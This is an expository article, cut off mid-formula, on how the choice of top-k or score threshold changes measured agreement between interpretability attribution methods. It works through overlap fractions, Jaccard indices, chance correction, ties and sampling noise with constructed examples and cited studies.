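# How Threshold Choices Affect Measured Agreement Between Interpretability Methods

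## From importance scores to a claim that two methods agree

Interpretability research tries to explain why a machine-learning model produces the outputs it does. One of its main tools is the attribution method, which scores how much each item contributes to a model's output. The items may be the words of a sentence, the pixels of an image, the entries on a loan application, or the neurons and connections inside the network. Dozens of these methods exist, and two of them often give different scores for the same prediction, so researchers measure how much methods agree. Usually they keep only the highest-scoring items from each method and count how many appear in both selections. They have to choose a cutoff for what counts as highest-scoring, and the measured agreement can depend heavily on that choice.

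### What an attribution method produces

For an input with n features, an attribution method returns n scores. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes these as a vector that divides credit or blame for a prediction among the features. Features with positive scores pushed the model towards its output, and those with negative scores pushed it away. Researchers usually pick the "top" features by the absolute value of their scores.

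Gradient-based methods compute how fast the output changes as each feature changes slightly. Integrated gradients, a popular variant, adds up these rates along a straight path from a neutral reference input to the real one. Perturbation-based methods alter the input and record the model's output. LIME fits a linear model to the outputs for many altered copies of the input. SHAP estimates each feature's Shapley value, a quantity from game theory equal to the average change in the prediction when that feature joins the others in random order.

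The same idea works inside a network. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) studies edge attribution patching, which scores a connection by multiplying the change in its signal between a normal input and a deliberately altered one by the gradient of the model's loss. The product estimates how much the loss would change if the altered signal replaced the normal one. GPT-2 small, an early language model that researchers still study, has 32,491 connections in this scheme, and the technique scores them all in two forward passes and one backward pass. A researcher can then keep the few hundred highest-scoring connections and call them a circuit, the part of the network held responsible for some behaviour.

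Two methods can give different scores without either being wrong. Sarpong and Commey give the example of a model that multiplies its two features, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂, at the input (1, 1). With (0, 0) as the reference point, integrated gradients gives each feature a score of 1/2. With (1, 0) as the reference point, only the second feature changes along the path, and the scores become 0 and 1. The model and the prediction are the same in both calculations, but the first set of scores describes the change from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and the second describes the change from (1, 0) to (1, 1).

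### Why researchers compare methods, and what agreement leaves open

People want explanations to be faithful. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation represents the model's behaviour for a particular input. A clinician may use an explanation to check that a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence. In the United States, a lender who refuses credit must tell the applicant the principal reasons, and if a model made the decision, those reasons should be the model's.

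People usually can't read the true reasons for a prediction off a complex model, so practitioners compare explanations from more than one method. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, 22 of whom almost always used several methods on the same prediction. Software now supports this practice. *XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface that displays two versions of SHAP beside LIME and a set of extracted decision rules, and leaves users to judge agreement by eye.

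Comparing methods also has a scientific purpose, because a finding that rests on one method may be a finding about that method. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, fine-tuned three chest X-ray classifiers and measured how much each one's attribution maps changed in the process. With LayerCAM, InceptionV3 had more stable maps than DenseNet201, scoring 0.777 against 0.699. With Grad-CAM++, the order reversed, with InceptionV3 scoring 0.643 and DenseNet201 scoring 0.690. Two researchers who each used only one of these methods would have drawn opposite conclusions about which network was more stable.

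*Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021) rejects the practice of treating agreement between methods as a sign that they are right. The paper calls this "agreement as evaluation" and traces it to a 2019 paper by Jain and Wallace, who had cast doubt on one kind of explanation partly because it correlated weakly with others. Neely and colleagues argue that without a known correct answer to compare against, a high correlation between two rankings shows only that the rankings are similar. Low agreement doesn't show that either ranking is wrong, since several different rankings may be equally faithful summaries of a complicated model.

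Even tests that look independent can turn out to be comparisons between methods. A common check on faithfulness alters the words that a method scored highest and records how far the model's confidence drops. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, pointed out that this check is an attribution method too. If one deletes a single word and records the drop, one has computed that word's score under the method called leave-one-out. They ran the check on three methods for a sentiment classifier, and each method won when the alteration resembled its own workings:

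- When the check deleted words, leave-one-out came first, with an average drop of 0.541 against 0.477 and 0.466.
- When the check replaced words with plausible alternatives, the winner was Marg, which itself averages over plausible alternatives.
- When the check overwrote the unimportant words with blank padding, the winner was HEDGE, which also uses padding.

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*. They used a sparse autoencoder for GPT-2 small, an auxiliary network that rewrites the model's internal activity as a long list of mostly inactive features. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict the sentiment of film reviews from these features, and scored the features' contributions with SHAP, integrated gradients and a simpler gradient method. Then they nudged each of 116 features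 inside GPT-2 and measured how much the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" changed.

The three methods reduce to the same formula for the linear probe, so they agreed perfectly. But their scores had a rank correlation of only 0.26 with the size of the measured effects and about −0.05 with the direction of those effects. The methods differ for a probe with a hidden layer, and there their scores correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80. Those scores correlated with the size of the effects at 0.20 to 0.28, and none had a statistically significant correlation with direction.

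Some of this shortfall may also arise because the scores explain the probe, whereas the nudges act on GPT-2, and the two may not use a feature in the same way. The perfect agreement in the linear case followed from algebra and would have appeared whatever GPT-2 was doing. Methods that share much of their computation tend to agree for that reason alone, so Neely and colleagues left pairs of closely related methods out of their averages.

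Hanna and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about circuits. Some circuits from edge attribution patching failed to reproduce the model's behaviour, even though they overlapped heavily with reference circuits that researchers had found by direct intervention. Agreement and faithfulness are separate quantities, and the cutoff problem concerns how agreement is measured.

### Four steps from scores to a number

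A typical comparison of two methods runs as follows.

1. Score. The researcher runs both methods on the same model and input, and obtains two lists of n scores.
2. Cut. The researcher picks a cutoff, which is any rule that divides the items into selected and not selected. One kind of rule fixes the number of items: the top-k set holds the k items with the highest scores. Another kind fixes a score: a value threshold selects every item that scores above it.
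3. Form sets. Each list of scores becomes a plain set of items, and the scores drop out of the calculation. An item that only just made the cut now counts the same as the item in first place, and an item that only just missed counts the same as the one in last place.
4. Measure overlap. The researcher counts the shared items and divides by something, so that the result lies between 0 and 1.

Shanklin and colleagues call the top-k rule the most common way of turning scores into a selection. Elangovan and Ting instead used a value threshold. They rescaled each X-ray map to run from 0 to 1, kept the pixels above 0.2, and measured the overlap between the resulting masks. Their stability figures of 0.777 and 0.643 are therefore overlaps at that threshold. They compared one method's maps before and after fine-tuning, but the calculation is the same when comparing two methods.

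Step 3 discards information, but practitioners have a reason to accept the loss. Scores from different methods come in different units, while sets of feature names have no units and can be compared directly. LIME returns the coefficients of a linear model and SHAP returns shares of a prediction, so a score of 0.3 may not mean the same thing in both. All but one of the data scientists interviewed by Krishna and colleagues considered the raw values not directly comparable. Most looked at the top five to ten features, and 21 of the 25 called the set of top features the most critical piece of information they used.

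### The overlap fraction and the Jaccard index

Two measures dominate step 4. Suppose each method has selected k items, and m of those items appear in both selections. The overlap fraction is

o = m / k,

the share of one method's selection that the other method also selected. The Jaccard index divides by the number of different items that appear in at least one selection:

J = (items in both sets) / (items in either set).

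Researchers who work with images or circuits often call it intersection over union, or IoU.

When the two sets have equal size, each measure determines the other. The two selections contain 2k entries between them, but this count includes every shared item twice, so the number of different items is 2k − m. Hence J = m / (2k − m), and dividing top and bottom by k gives

J = o / (2 − o).

If the methods share half their items, the overlap fraction o is 0.5 and the Jaccard index J is 0.5 / 1.5, or 0.33. An overlap fraction of 0.75 becomes a Jaccard index of 0.6, and 0.9 becomes 0.82. The reverse conversion is o = 2J / (1 + J). The two measures are equal only at 0 and 1. Between those values J is lower, and the gap is largest, at 0.17, when o is a little under 0.6. If one paper reports 0.5 and another reports 0.33, the amount of sharing may therefore be the same.

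The conversion from overlap fraction to Jaccard index holds for a single pair of sets but generally not for averages. If two methods select identical words in one sentence and entirely different words in another, the average overlap fraction and the average Jaccard index are both 0.5, but applying the formula to the average overlap fraction gives 0.33. Published figures are nearly always averages over many inputs, so readers can convert them only roughly.

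The overlap of top-k sets entered interpretability research through work on a different problem. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017, published at AAAI in 2019), Ghorbani, Abid and Zou tested whether a change to an image too small for people to notice could alter an explanation while the model's answer stayed the same. They measured the alteration in two ways. Rank correlation compares how two score lists order all the items, while top-k intersection counts how many of the k most important features remain in the top k after the change. They justified top-k intersection on the grounds that in many settings only the most important features are of explanatory interest.

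For ImageNet photographs, they set k at 1,000 pixels. Across 512 images, random noise at the highest strength they tried reduced the average overlap to below 30 per cent for all three attribution methods, without any deliberate attack.

Several groups published defences against such attacks between 2019 and 2021 and used the same measures, according to Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2023) in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*. Kamath and colleagues also object that top-k intersection counts a shift of one or two pixels as a complete miss, so harmless noise can look like a strong attack. By then Krishna and colleagues had applied the formula, which is the overlap fraction o, to pairs of methods explaining the same prediction, under the name "feature agreement". The value of k received less attention than the formula. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023), in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation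 Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, described the influence of k on results as largely understudied.

### Eight tokens, two methods, several answers

A small constructed example shows how much can turn on k. Two methods score the eight tokens (words or pieces of words) of a short sentence:

| Token | a | b | c | d | e | f | g | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
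| Method A | .30 | .28 | .12 | .11 | .10 | .05 | .03 | .01 |
| Method B | .29 | .30 | .11 | .10 | .12 | .04 | .03 | .01 |

The scores are nearly identical. No token's score differs by more than .02 between the methods, and the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two rows is 0.99. Anyone looking at the two rows as bar charts would say that the methods agree: a and b matter most, then c, d and e matter somewhat, and the rest hardly at all. The top-k sets give these results:

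| k | Top-k set, method A | Top-k set, method B | Shared tokens | o | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | b | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | a, b | b, a | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | a, b, c | b, a, e | 2 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| 4 | a, b, c, d | b, a, e, c | 3 | 0.75 | 0.6 |
| 5 | a, b, c, d, e | b, a, e, c, d | 5 | 1 | 1 |

The methods disagree completely at k = 1 and agree completely at k = 2. Agreement then falls to 0.5, returns to 1 at k = 5, and stays there for every larger k. These changes come only from the choice of k, because the scores stay the same.

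Agreement changes with k because the scores are unevenly spaced. At k = 1 the cut falls between a and b, which are .02 apart under method A and .01 apart in the opposite order under method B, so a trivial difference decides which token is selected. At k = 2 the cut falls in a gap of at least .16 under both methods, so differences of .01 or .02 cannot change which tokens are selected. At k = 3 and k = 4 the cut falls among c, d and e, whose scores span only .02, so their order is again close to arbitrary. At k = 5 the cut reaches the next gap. *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (2022) gives a similar toy sentiment example, in which slightly different token scores produce very different rank orders.

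J also depends on the cutoff when features are selected by a value threshold. At a threshold of 0.295, method A selects only a and method B selects only b, so J is 0. At 0.2, both select a and b, so J is 1. At 0.115, method A selects a, b and c while method B selects a, b and e, so J is 0.5.

Value thresholds can also produce sets of different sizes, which top-k selection avoids. At a threshold of .285, method A still selects only a, but method B now selects both a and b. As a result, o has no single k to divide by, and the conversion formula does not apply. J is 0.5, even though method B selected everything that method A did.

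## Rules for drawing the cutoff, and what happens to items near it

In the eight-token example, agreement was complete when the cut fell in a wide gap between scores, and erratic when it fell among nearly equal scores. Researchers rarely look for such gaps. They apply a rule that sets the cut regardless of where the gaps are. The rules differ mainly in whether they fix a number of items, a share of the input, a score, or the model's performance.

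### What each rule holds fixed

The simplest rule fixes k, the number of top-scoring features selected. Kamp and colleagues list the values that earlier researchers chose. In 2021 Jesus and colleagues used six features for a fraud analysis task. In 2022 Bastings and colleagues used one or two tokens, because they were looking for specific shortcut cues. Krishna and colleagues used a quarter of the average sentence length in their data, which came to 11. Because a fixed k doesn't account for gaps between scores, it can leave out a token that scores almost as high as the last one selected, or include tokens that hardly matter.

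Other researchers fix the fraction of items selected, q = k/n, where n is the number of items, so that k grows with the input. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) compares explanations across models that perform about equally well, and reports top-k overlap at 5, 10, 20 and 25 per cent. Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, tested faithfulness by deleting the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of tokens and averaging the results. They point out that choosing k separately for each dataset makes scores incomparable across datasets. Fractions work badly on short inputs, since 5 per cent of a ten-word sentence is half a word.

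A value threshold is a fixed minimum score. In 2019 Camburu and colleagues counted a token as salient if it scored above 0.1, though they showed users a constant 5 or 10 tokens. Kamp and colleagues object that scores tend to shrink as sentences get longer, so the same threshold is stricter for longer sentences. A researcher can instead tie the threshold to the model's output. In *ADAG* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues traced circuits in the language model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by summing the model's five highest logits (its raw scores for possible next tokens) and keeping each neuron whose attribution exceeded 0.5 per cent of that sum.

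Another option is to keep adding items, from the highest score down, until they account for a fixed share of the total score, say 75 per cent. The resulting set is small if a few items hold most of the score and large if many items share it.

Where people have marked the words that justify a label, researchers can set k to the average number marked. Mihaila (2026), in *Learning to Explain*, did this for three text datasets, setting k to 3 for SST-2 (sentiment of film reviews), 15 for CoLA (grammatical errors) and 9 for HateXplain (hate speech). Mihaila then took the k highest-scoring words from each of twelve attribution methods and compared them with the words people had marked.

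On CoLA the cutoff excluded very little. Mihaila kept every token in sentences shorter than 15 tokens. The twelve methods recovered 88 to 100 per cent of the words people had marked, but only about a fifth of the words they selected were marked. Five methods recovered every marked word, and their results imply that people had marked at most about three words per sentence, roughly a fifth of K. This mismatch may have arisen because Mihaila calculated K from the training sentences, which a language model had annotated. With such a loose cutoff, the methods scored similarly. Their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, ranged from 0.32 to 0.36 on CoLA, compared with 0.13 to 0.35 on SST-2.

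Mihaila's own method, ExpNet, used a value threshold of 0.5 instead, and kept the top token if none scored that high. It reached an F1 score of 0.468 on CoLA, while the best of the twelve reached 0.356. But some of the older methods did slightly better than ExpNet on CoLA and HateXplain when scored by a measure of ranking quality that needs no cutoff. Part of ExpNet's lead may therefore come from its cutoff rule.

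Circuit researchers can also set a required level of performance and let the number of components vary. They look for a small set of components that still produces the right output when the others are disabled. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, did this in two ways for models that predict the next step of a short formal proof. One search looked for a compact set that preserved the model's exact answers. The other started from a learned ranking of components and selected a set that kept the model's loss within a limit, such as 0.12. This rule ties the cutoff to what the selected components can do, but it doesn't single out one circuit, because different sets can preserve the same behaviour.

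### Sets of unequal size

A fixed k, a fixed fraction and a human average all give two methods the same number of items. A value threshold usually doesn't, because methods spread their scores differently. Suppose methods C and D put eight items in exactly the same order, and each method's scores add up to 1:

| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method C | .50 | .20 | .12 | .07 | .05 | .03 | .02 | .01 |
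| Method D | .20 | .18 | .16 | .14 | .12 | .10 | .06 | .04 |

Method C concentrates its scores on the first item, and method D spreads them out. Applying several rules to these scores gives:

| Rule | Items from C | Items from D | Jaccard index J |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Top quarter | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Score above .08 | 3 | 6 | 0.5 |
| Score above .2, after rescaling each method to run from 0 to 1 | 3 | 6 | 0.5 |
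| 75 per cent of the total score | 3 | 5 | 0.6 |

The two methods rank the items identically, but a value threshold halves their measured agreement. Rescaling puts the scores on a common range but leaves one method's scores concentrated and the other's spread out.

The 0.5 in the table is the highest value that sets of 3 and 6 can reach. Let the two sets have a and b items, with a no larger than b, and let them share m. The number of different items is a + b − m, so

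J = m / (a + b − m).

A larger m raises the numerator and lowers the denominator, so J is highest when m is as large as possible. The sets can't share more items than the smaller one holds, so the largest m is a, and then

J = a / (a + b − a) = a / b.

When two methods select different numbers of items, their Jaccard index (J) can't exceed the size of the smaller set divided by the size of the larger. For sets of 3 and 6, this size ceiling is 3/6, or 0.5. Two sets of three that share two items also have a J of 0.5, so a reader who sees only the index can't tell whether the methods chose different items or merely different numbers of items.

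### Signs, dimensions and word pieces

Before drawing a cutoff, the researcher has to turn a method's raw output into one score per item. How they do this can change which items are selected as much as the choice of k does.

One choice concerns negative scores. Suppose two methods score five words as follows:

| Word | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method E | −.50 | +.30 | +.10 | −.06 | +.02 |
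| Method F | +.45 | +.28 | −.12 | +.05 | +.02 |

With k = 4 and absolute values, both methods select words 1 to 4, so J is 1. If the researcher ranks the signed scores instead, method E selects words 2, 3, 4 and 5 while method F selects 1, 2, 4 and 5, and J falls to 0.6. If the researcher discards negative scores first, as Mihaila did, method E has only three words left to select and J is 0.4. Absolute values hide the methods' disagreement about the direction in which word 1 pushed the prediction, while signed scores reveal it but can drop the most influential word from method E's set.

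A similar problem arises when scoring a single word. A language model represents each word as a list of hundreds of numbers, and gradient-based methods often score each number separately, so the researcher has to combine these scores into one. A mean lets positive and negative scores cancel. The L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of squares, measures their size and ignores their signs. Suppose one word has scores of +.6 and −.6 and another has +.1 and +.1. The means are 0 and .1, so the second word ranks higher, but the L2 norms are about .85 and .14, so the first word ranks higher.

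Zaman and Belinkov measured how much the choice between the mean and the L2 norm matters. They gave multilingual models the same sentences in English and four other languages, matched up the words, and calculated the rank correlation between their scores. For a method that multiplies each input value by its gradient, the average correlation was .06 with the mean and .72 with the L2 norm. For integrated gradients, it rose from .19 to .61. For plain gradient saliency, whose scores are already absolute values, it stayed at .57.

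Language models also break rare words into pieces. *DePass* (2025) notes that scores may spread across these pieces, as with "Catalonia", which its model splits into "Catal" and "onia". Suppose "Catal" scores .20, "onia" .18 and "continent" .30. "Catalonia" ranks first with .38 if the researcher adds the scores of its pieces, but second with .20 if the researcher takes the highest of them, which was Mihaila's rule. Merging pieces also reduces n, so the same k becomes a larger fraction of the input.

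The rule for merging token scores doesn't always matter. *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (2024) combines token scores into one score for each worked example in a prompt. Taking the sum or the maximum gave the same overall trend for every method tested.

### Near-ties

Many attribution methods rely on random sampling, so a second run gives slightly different scores. Whether this changes the top-k set depends on the gap between rank k and rank k + 1. Suppose the true scores at these two ranks differ by Δ, and each run adds independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to both. The difference between the two noisy scores then has standard deviation √2·σ, and a run puts the items in the wrong order with probability

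P(swap) = Φ(−Δ / (√2·σ)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = .01 and a gap of .05, the probability is about 0.0002. With a gap of .01 it is 0.24, and two runs would disagree about which item belongs in the set 36 per cent of the time.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, ran SHAP repeatedly on the same models and inputs. For one refused loan applicant, the top three features were credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration in the first run, but savings status, checking account status and credit history in a second. They compared the differences between runs with a reference level, the differences expected if random noise disturbed a shared ranking. For a neural network on the credit dataset Give Me Some Credit, differences in the top-three set exceeded this reference in 49 per cent of comparisons between runs, while the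 overall distance between the score vectors exceeded its own reference in almost none.

Hwang and colleagues suggest that the features' scores are so close together that modest changes reorder them, but they didn't measure the gaps between scores within individual explanations. Swaps between third and fourth place can't account for all of the disagreement, because on the same dataset and model, the top feature differed between two runs in 42.9 per cent of comparisons.

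A researcher can test whether a ranking is statistically reliable before applying a cutoff. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, developed a procedure that confirms a top-k set only if every selected feature scores significantly higher than every unselected one. They also tested ranks one at a time from the top. On the German Credit dataset, at a 5 per cent error rate, they couldn't confirm even the top feature for more than a quarter of inputs.

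More sampling helps, but close scores make it expensive. By their formula, the number of samples needed to separate features i and j is roughly

n′ = (z / gap)² × (sᵢ² + sⱼ²),

where z is 1.96 for a 5 per cent error rate, the gap is the difference between the two scores, and sᵢ and sⱼ are the standard deviations of a single sample. If both standard deviations are .5, a gap of .05 needs about 770 samples and a gap of .01 needs about 19,200. Extra samples remove only sampling noise. If two methods differ because they define importance differently, the difference remains however long both of them run.

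### Exact ties

When items at the cutoff have equal scores, more sampling cannot separate them, and the tie-breaking rule determines which ones enter the set. Ties are common where many items score zero. For example, the exact Shapley value is zero for any feature that never affects the model's output.

Suppose two methods each score eight features, and k is 3. Method G gives feature 5 a score of .7 and every other feature zero. Method H gives feature 8 a score of .6 and every other feature zero. The methods have no important feature in common, but each set of three must also include two features that scored zero.

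| Tie-breaking rule | Method G selects | Method H selects | Overlap fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest position first | 5, 1, 2 | 8, 1, 2 | 0.67 |
| Random | 5 and two others | 8 and two others | 0.35 on average |
| Earliest first for G, latest first for H | 5, 1, 2 | 8, 7, 6 | 0 |

The 0.67 comes entirely from the shared default order, which puts features 1 and 2 into both sets. The random figure comes from adding up each feature's chance of entering both sets, which is 2/7 for features 5 and 8 and (2/7)² for each of the other six. The total is 1.06 shared features out of 3, on average. If the researcher does not select zeros, the sets shrink to {5} and {8} and the overlap is again 0.

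Published papers break ties in different ways. Mihaila takes the token that comes earlier in the sentence. Hwang and colleagues leave tied features in whatever order they come out of the default sort in NumPy, a standard numerical library. When they separately check the leading feature, they take the first tied one, so their two calculations can treat the same tie differently. Both papers' choices are reasonable but arbitrary, and few readers would think to ask about them. Tie-breaking can have a large effect in circuits, where Sheng and Fu found that the overlap between sets of attention heads fell sharply once they broke ties at random.

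### Attribution separability

If noise near the boundary causes the trouble, a researcher could look for a rank where the boundary is clear. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, proposed a way to do so in August 2026. They run an attribution method many times on the same input, so that each feature has a distribution of scores instead of a single score. They order the features by average score and measure how far the distributions p and q of two features overlap:

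d(p, q) = 1 − ∫ min(p, q) / ∫ max(p, q).

The measure d is one minus a Jaccard index for curves, which is the area under both curves divided by the area under at least one. It is 0 when the distributions coincide and 1 when they don't overlap. If both are normal with standard deviation σ and their averages differ by Δ, the formula becomes d = (2Φ(z) − 1) / Φ(z), with z = Δ / 2σ. Conti and colleagues mostly require d to be at least 0.9. For normal distributions, this threshold corresponds to a gap of about 2.7 standard deviations, and a single run would reverse the order of two features that far apart about 3 per cent of the time.

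They call a method k-stable on an input if k is the largest number of top features whose distributions are all at least this far apart. Their formal definition covers every pair of those features, but their explanation in words mentions only consecutive pairs.

On either reading, k-stability tests the order within the top k but not the cutoff after it. If the top four features are well separated but the top five are not, the method is 4-stable, yet the fifth feature overlaps with at least one of the first four. On the consecutive reading, it must overlap with the fourth. A cutoff after the fourth feature would therefore divide features that overlap.

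An appendix to the paper gives the test needed for a cutoff. The test compares every selected feature with every unselected one and ignores the order within each group. It works whether the cutoff is a top-k set, a value threshold or a share of the total score.

Conti and colleagues applied k-stability to LIME, SHAP, random scores and DiCE, which uses altered inputs that change the prediction. They used four tabular datasets and ran each method 50 times on each of 50 inputs. For a random forest model, SHAP was at least as stable as LIME on every input in the Churn and Diabetes datasets, on 96 per cent in Mobile and on 74 per cent in Heart Disease. DiCE did little better than chance on Mobile, where random scores equalled or beat it on 82 per cent of inputs.

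The appendix test was more useful for choosing k. For LIME on Churn, the top four features formed a clearly separate group on about 30 per cent of inputs, and the top six did so on about 60 per cent. A smaller k isn't necessarily safer, because the fourth and fifth features may be hard to tell apart while the sixth is well separated from the seventh. On Mobile, most inputs had no clearly separate top-k group at any k.

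As Conti and colleagues point out, a method that returned the same arbitrary numbers on every run would look perfectly stable on this test. SHAP got perfect results on Churn and Diabetes because its scores barely changed between runs, so even a tiny gap counted as complete separation. The same would happen with integrated gradients and any other method without random sampling. For those methods, a clear boundary on this test doesn't show that the gap is wide enough to survive a change of method.

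## Why overlap depends on how many items are selected

Even if every cutoff fell in a wide gap between scores, overlap would depend on how many items lay above the cutoff. Two large selections from the same list have to share many items, while two small ones may share none. An overlap of 0.4 could therefore mean strong agreement or none, depending on the fraction of items each method selected.

### The chance level

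Suppose two methods each select k of n items, and the two selections have nothing to do with each other. Each item in the second set has a probability of k/n of also being in the first. The second set has k items, so the expected number of shared items is

k × k/n = k²/n.

Dividing by k gives an expected overlap fraction of k/n, which is the selected fraction q. If two unrelated methods each select 30 per cent of the tokens, their overlap fraction will average 0.3. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) derives the same result for a top-scoring set and a random set of equal size.

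Putting o = q into the conversion formula gives a Jaccard index of about q / (2 − q), or k / (2n − k). For 1,000 items, the chance levels are:

| Selected fraction q | k | Shared items expected by chance | Overlap fraction o | Jaccard index J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 0.1 | .01 | .005 |
| 10% | 100 | 10 | .10 | .053 |
| 30% | 300 | 90 | .30 | .18 |
| 50% | 500 | 250 | .50 | .33 |
| 90% | 900 | 810 | .90 | .82 |
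| 100% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 1 |

For large selections, much of this overlap is unavoidable. If each method selects 900 of 1,000 items, each leaves out 100, so together they leave out at most 200 different items. They therefore share at least 800, and J is at least 0.8. More generally, when k is more than half of n, the sets share at least 2k − n items. When k equals n, both methods select every item, so J is always 1. In the eight-token example, J was 1 from k = 5 upwards, but at k = 8 it had to be.

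The formula for J slightly understates the true average. Each additional shared item raises J by more than the last because the denominator shrinks. J is therefore a convex function of the number shared, so draws with above-average overlap raise the average more than draws with below-average overlap lower it. With n = 10 and k = 3, unrelated sets share zero, one, two or three items with probabilities of 35/120, 63/120, 21/120 and 1/120. The corresponding values of J are 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 1, which average 0.201, while the formula gives 0.176. The error is largest at k = 1, where the true average is 1/n and the formula gives roughly half that. *Fuzzy Jaccard Index* (2020) recommends the formula as an accurate substitute when n is large and the exact calculation is slow.

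In *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors*, Han and Kim (2026) give a chance level of 0.020 for two methods that each pick the top 20 positions in a DNA sequence of 512. They warn that people sometimes read agreement scores as if 0.5 were a natural midpoint. A J of 0.5 would be 25 times the chance level in their setting, but exactly the chance level for two methods that each select two-thirds of the items.

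Sets of unequal size also overlap by chance. Unrelated sets of a and b items drawn from n share ab/n items on average, and *Probabilistic, statistical and algorithmic aspects of the similarity of texts* (2015) obtains the exact mean of J by summing over every possible number of shared items. At a threshold of .08, methods C and D from the previous section selected 3 and 6 of eight items, and their J of 0.5 was the highest those sizes allow. Unrelated sets of the same sizes would average 0.35 and reach 0.5 in 36 per cent of cases, so even the highest possible J at this threshold is weak evidence that the methods agree.

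Researchers can also calculate how often chance alone would produce the observed overlap. The number of shared items follows the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) uses it to calculate a p-value for the overlap between two sets of ten attention heads, the components that move information between words. In GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads, two unrelated sets of ten would share 0.69 heads on average, and four or more about 0.2 per cent of the time. Four shared heads give a J of only 0.25, so even this modest overlap is strong evidence against unrelated selection. However, the p-value can be small even when most of the heads in each set differ, as six of the ten do here.

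### Correcting for chance

One remedy is to subtract the chance level and rescale:

corrected overlap = (o − q) / (1 − q).

The numerator is the overlap beyond chance, and the denominator is the maximum possible overlap beyond chance. The ratio is 1 for identical sets and averages 0 for unrelated ones.

This is the consistency index that Kuncheva, in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*, proposed in 2007. Kuncheva was studying feature selection, the choice of which input variables a model should use, and wanted to know whether repeated runs of one procedure chose the same variables. The paper writes the index as

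(rn − k²) / (k(n − k)),

where r is the number of shared features. Dividing top and bottom by kn turns this into the corrected overlap above. In Kuncheva's worked example, two runs each pick three of ten features and share two of them. The overlap fraction is 0.67, the chance level is 0.3, and the index is 11/21, or 0.52.

Kuncheva required such an index to rise with the number of shared features, have limits that don't depend on n or k, and take a constant value for unrelated selections. To show why the last requirement matters, Kuncheva generated ten random orderings of the features and compared their top-k sets. The average Jaccard index rose with k even though the orderings were unrelated, while the corrected index stayed near zero.

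Negative values are hard to interpret when few items are selected. When k is no more than half of n, the lowest possible corrected overlap is −q / (1 − q), which is −1 at q = 50 per cent but only −0.01 at q = 1 per cent. With a small selection, two methods that select no items in common therefore score almost the same as two unrelated methods. Han and Kim similarly treat their own corrected scores of about −0.04 as uninformative, not as a sign that the method avoids the right answer.

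The same correction works for other measures, but it gives different numbers, so a reader needs to know which measure the researcher corrected. Han and Kim write the correction as (s − π) / (1 − π) for a score s with chance level π. In Kuncheva's example, the Jaccard index is 0.5 and its chance level is approximately 0.18, so its corrected value is 0.39, while the corrected overlap fraction is 0.52.

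Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, extended Kuncheva's requirements to five:

1. The measure is defined for any collection of sets, including sets of different sizes.
2. It falls whenever the choice of features varies more from set to set.
3. Its upper and lower bounds don't depend on the number of features or the number selected.
4. It reaches its maximum if the sets are identical, and only then.
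5. Its expected value is constant when the selections are random.

They checked 15 published measures, and none met all five. The Jaccard index fails only the fifth. Kuncheva's index fails the first because it requires sets of equal size. Their own measure equals Kuncheva's index when the sizes are equal. It also equals Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure of agreement between raters, if each run of a selection procedure is treated as a rater who marks every feature "selected" or "not selected".

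Chance correction doesn't remove the problem of unequal sizes. Methods C and D rank the items identically, but the measure of Nogueira and colleagues gives them only 0.24. This low score follows from the fourth requirement, since the selected sets aren't identical. The chance correction is also less accurate here, because Nogueira and colleagues had in mind repeated runs of one algorithm, whose set sizes vary around a common average. If one method always selects 3 of 8 items and the other always selects 6, their measure averages −0.14 for unrelated selections, not 0.

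### The same two methods at different cutoffs

Correcting for chance makes unrelated methods score about zero at every cutoff. It doesn't make related methods score the same at every cutoff.

Suppose two methods score a very large number of items, their scores follow a joint normal distribution, and the correlation between them is ρ = 0.8. For simplicity, each method selects the items with the highest signed scores. Let z be the score that cuts off the top fraction q on a standard normal scale. The overlap fraction is then

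o = q + (1 / 2πq) ∫ exp(−z² / (1 + sin θ)) dθ,

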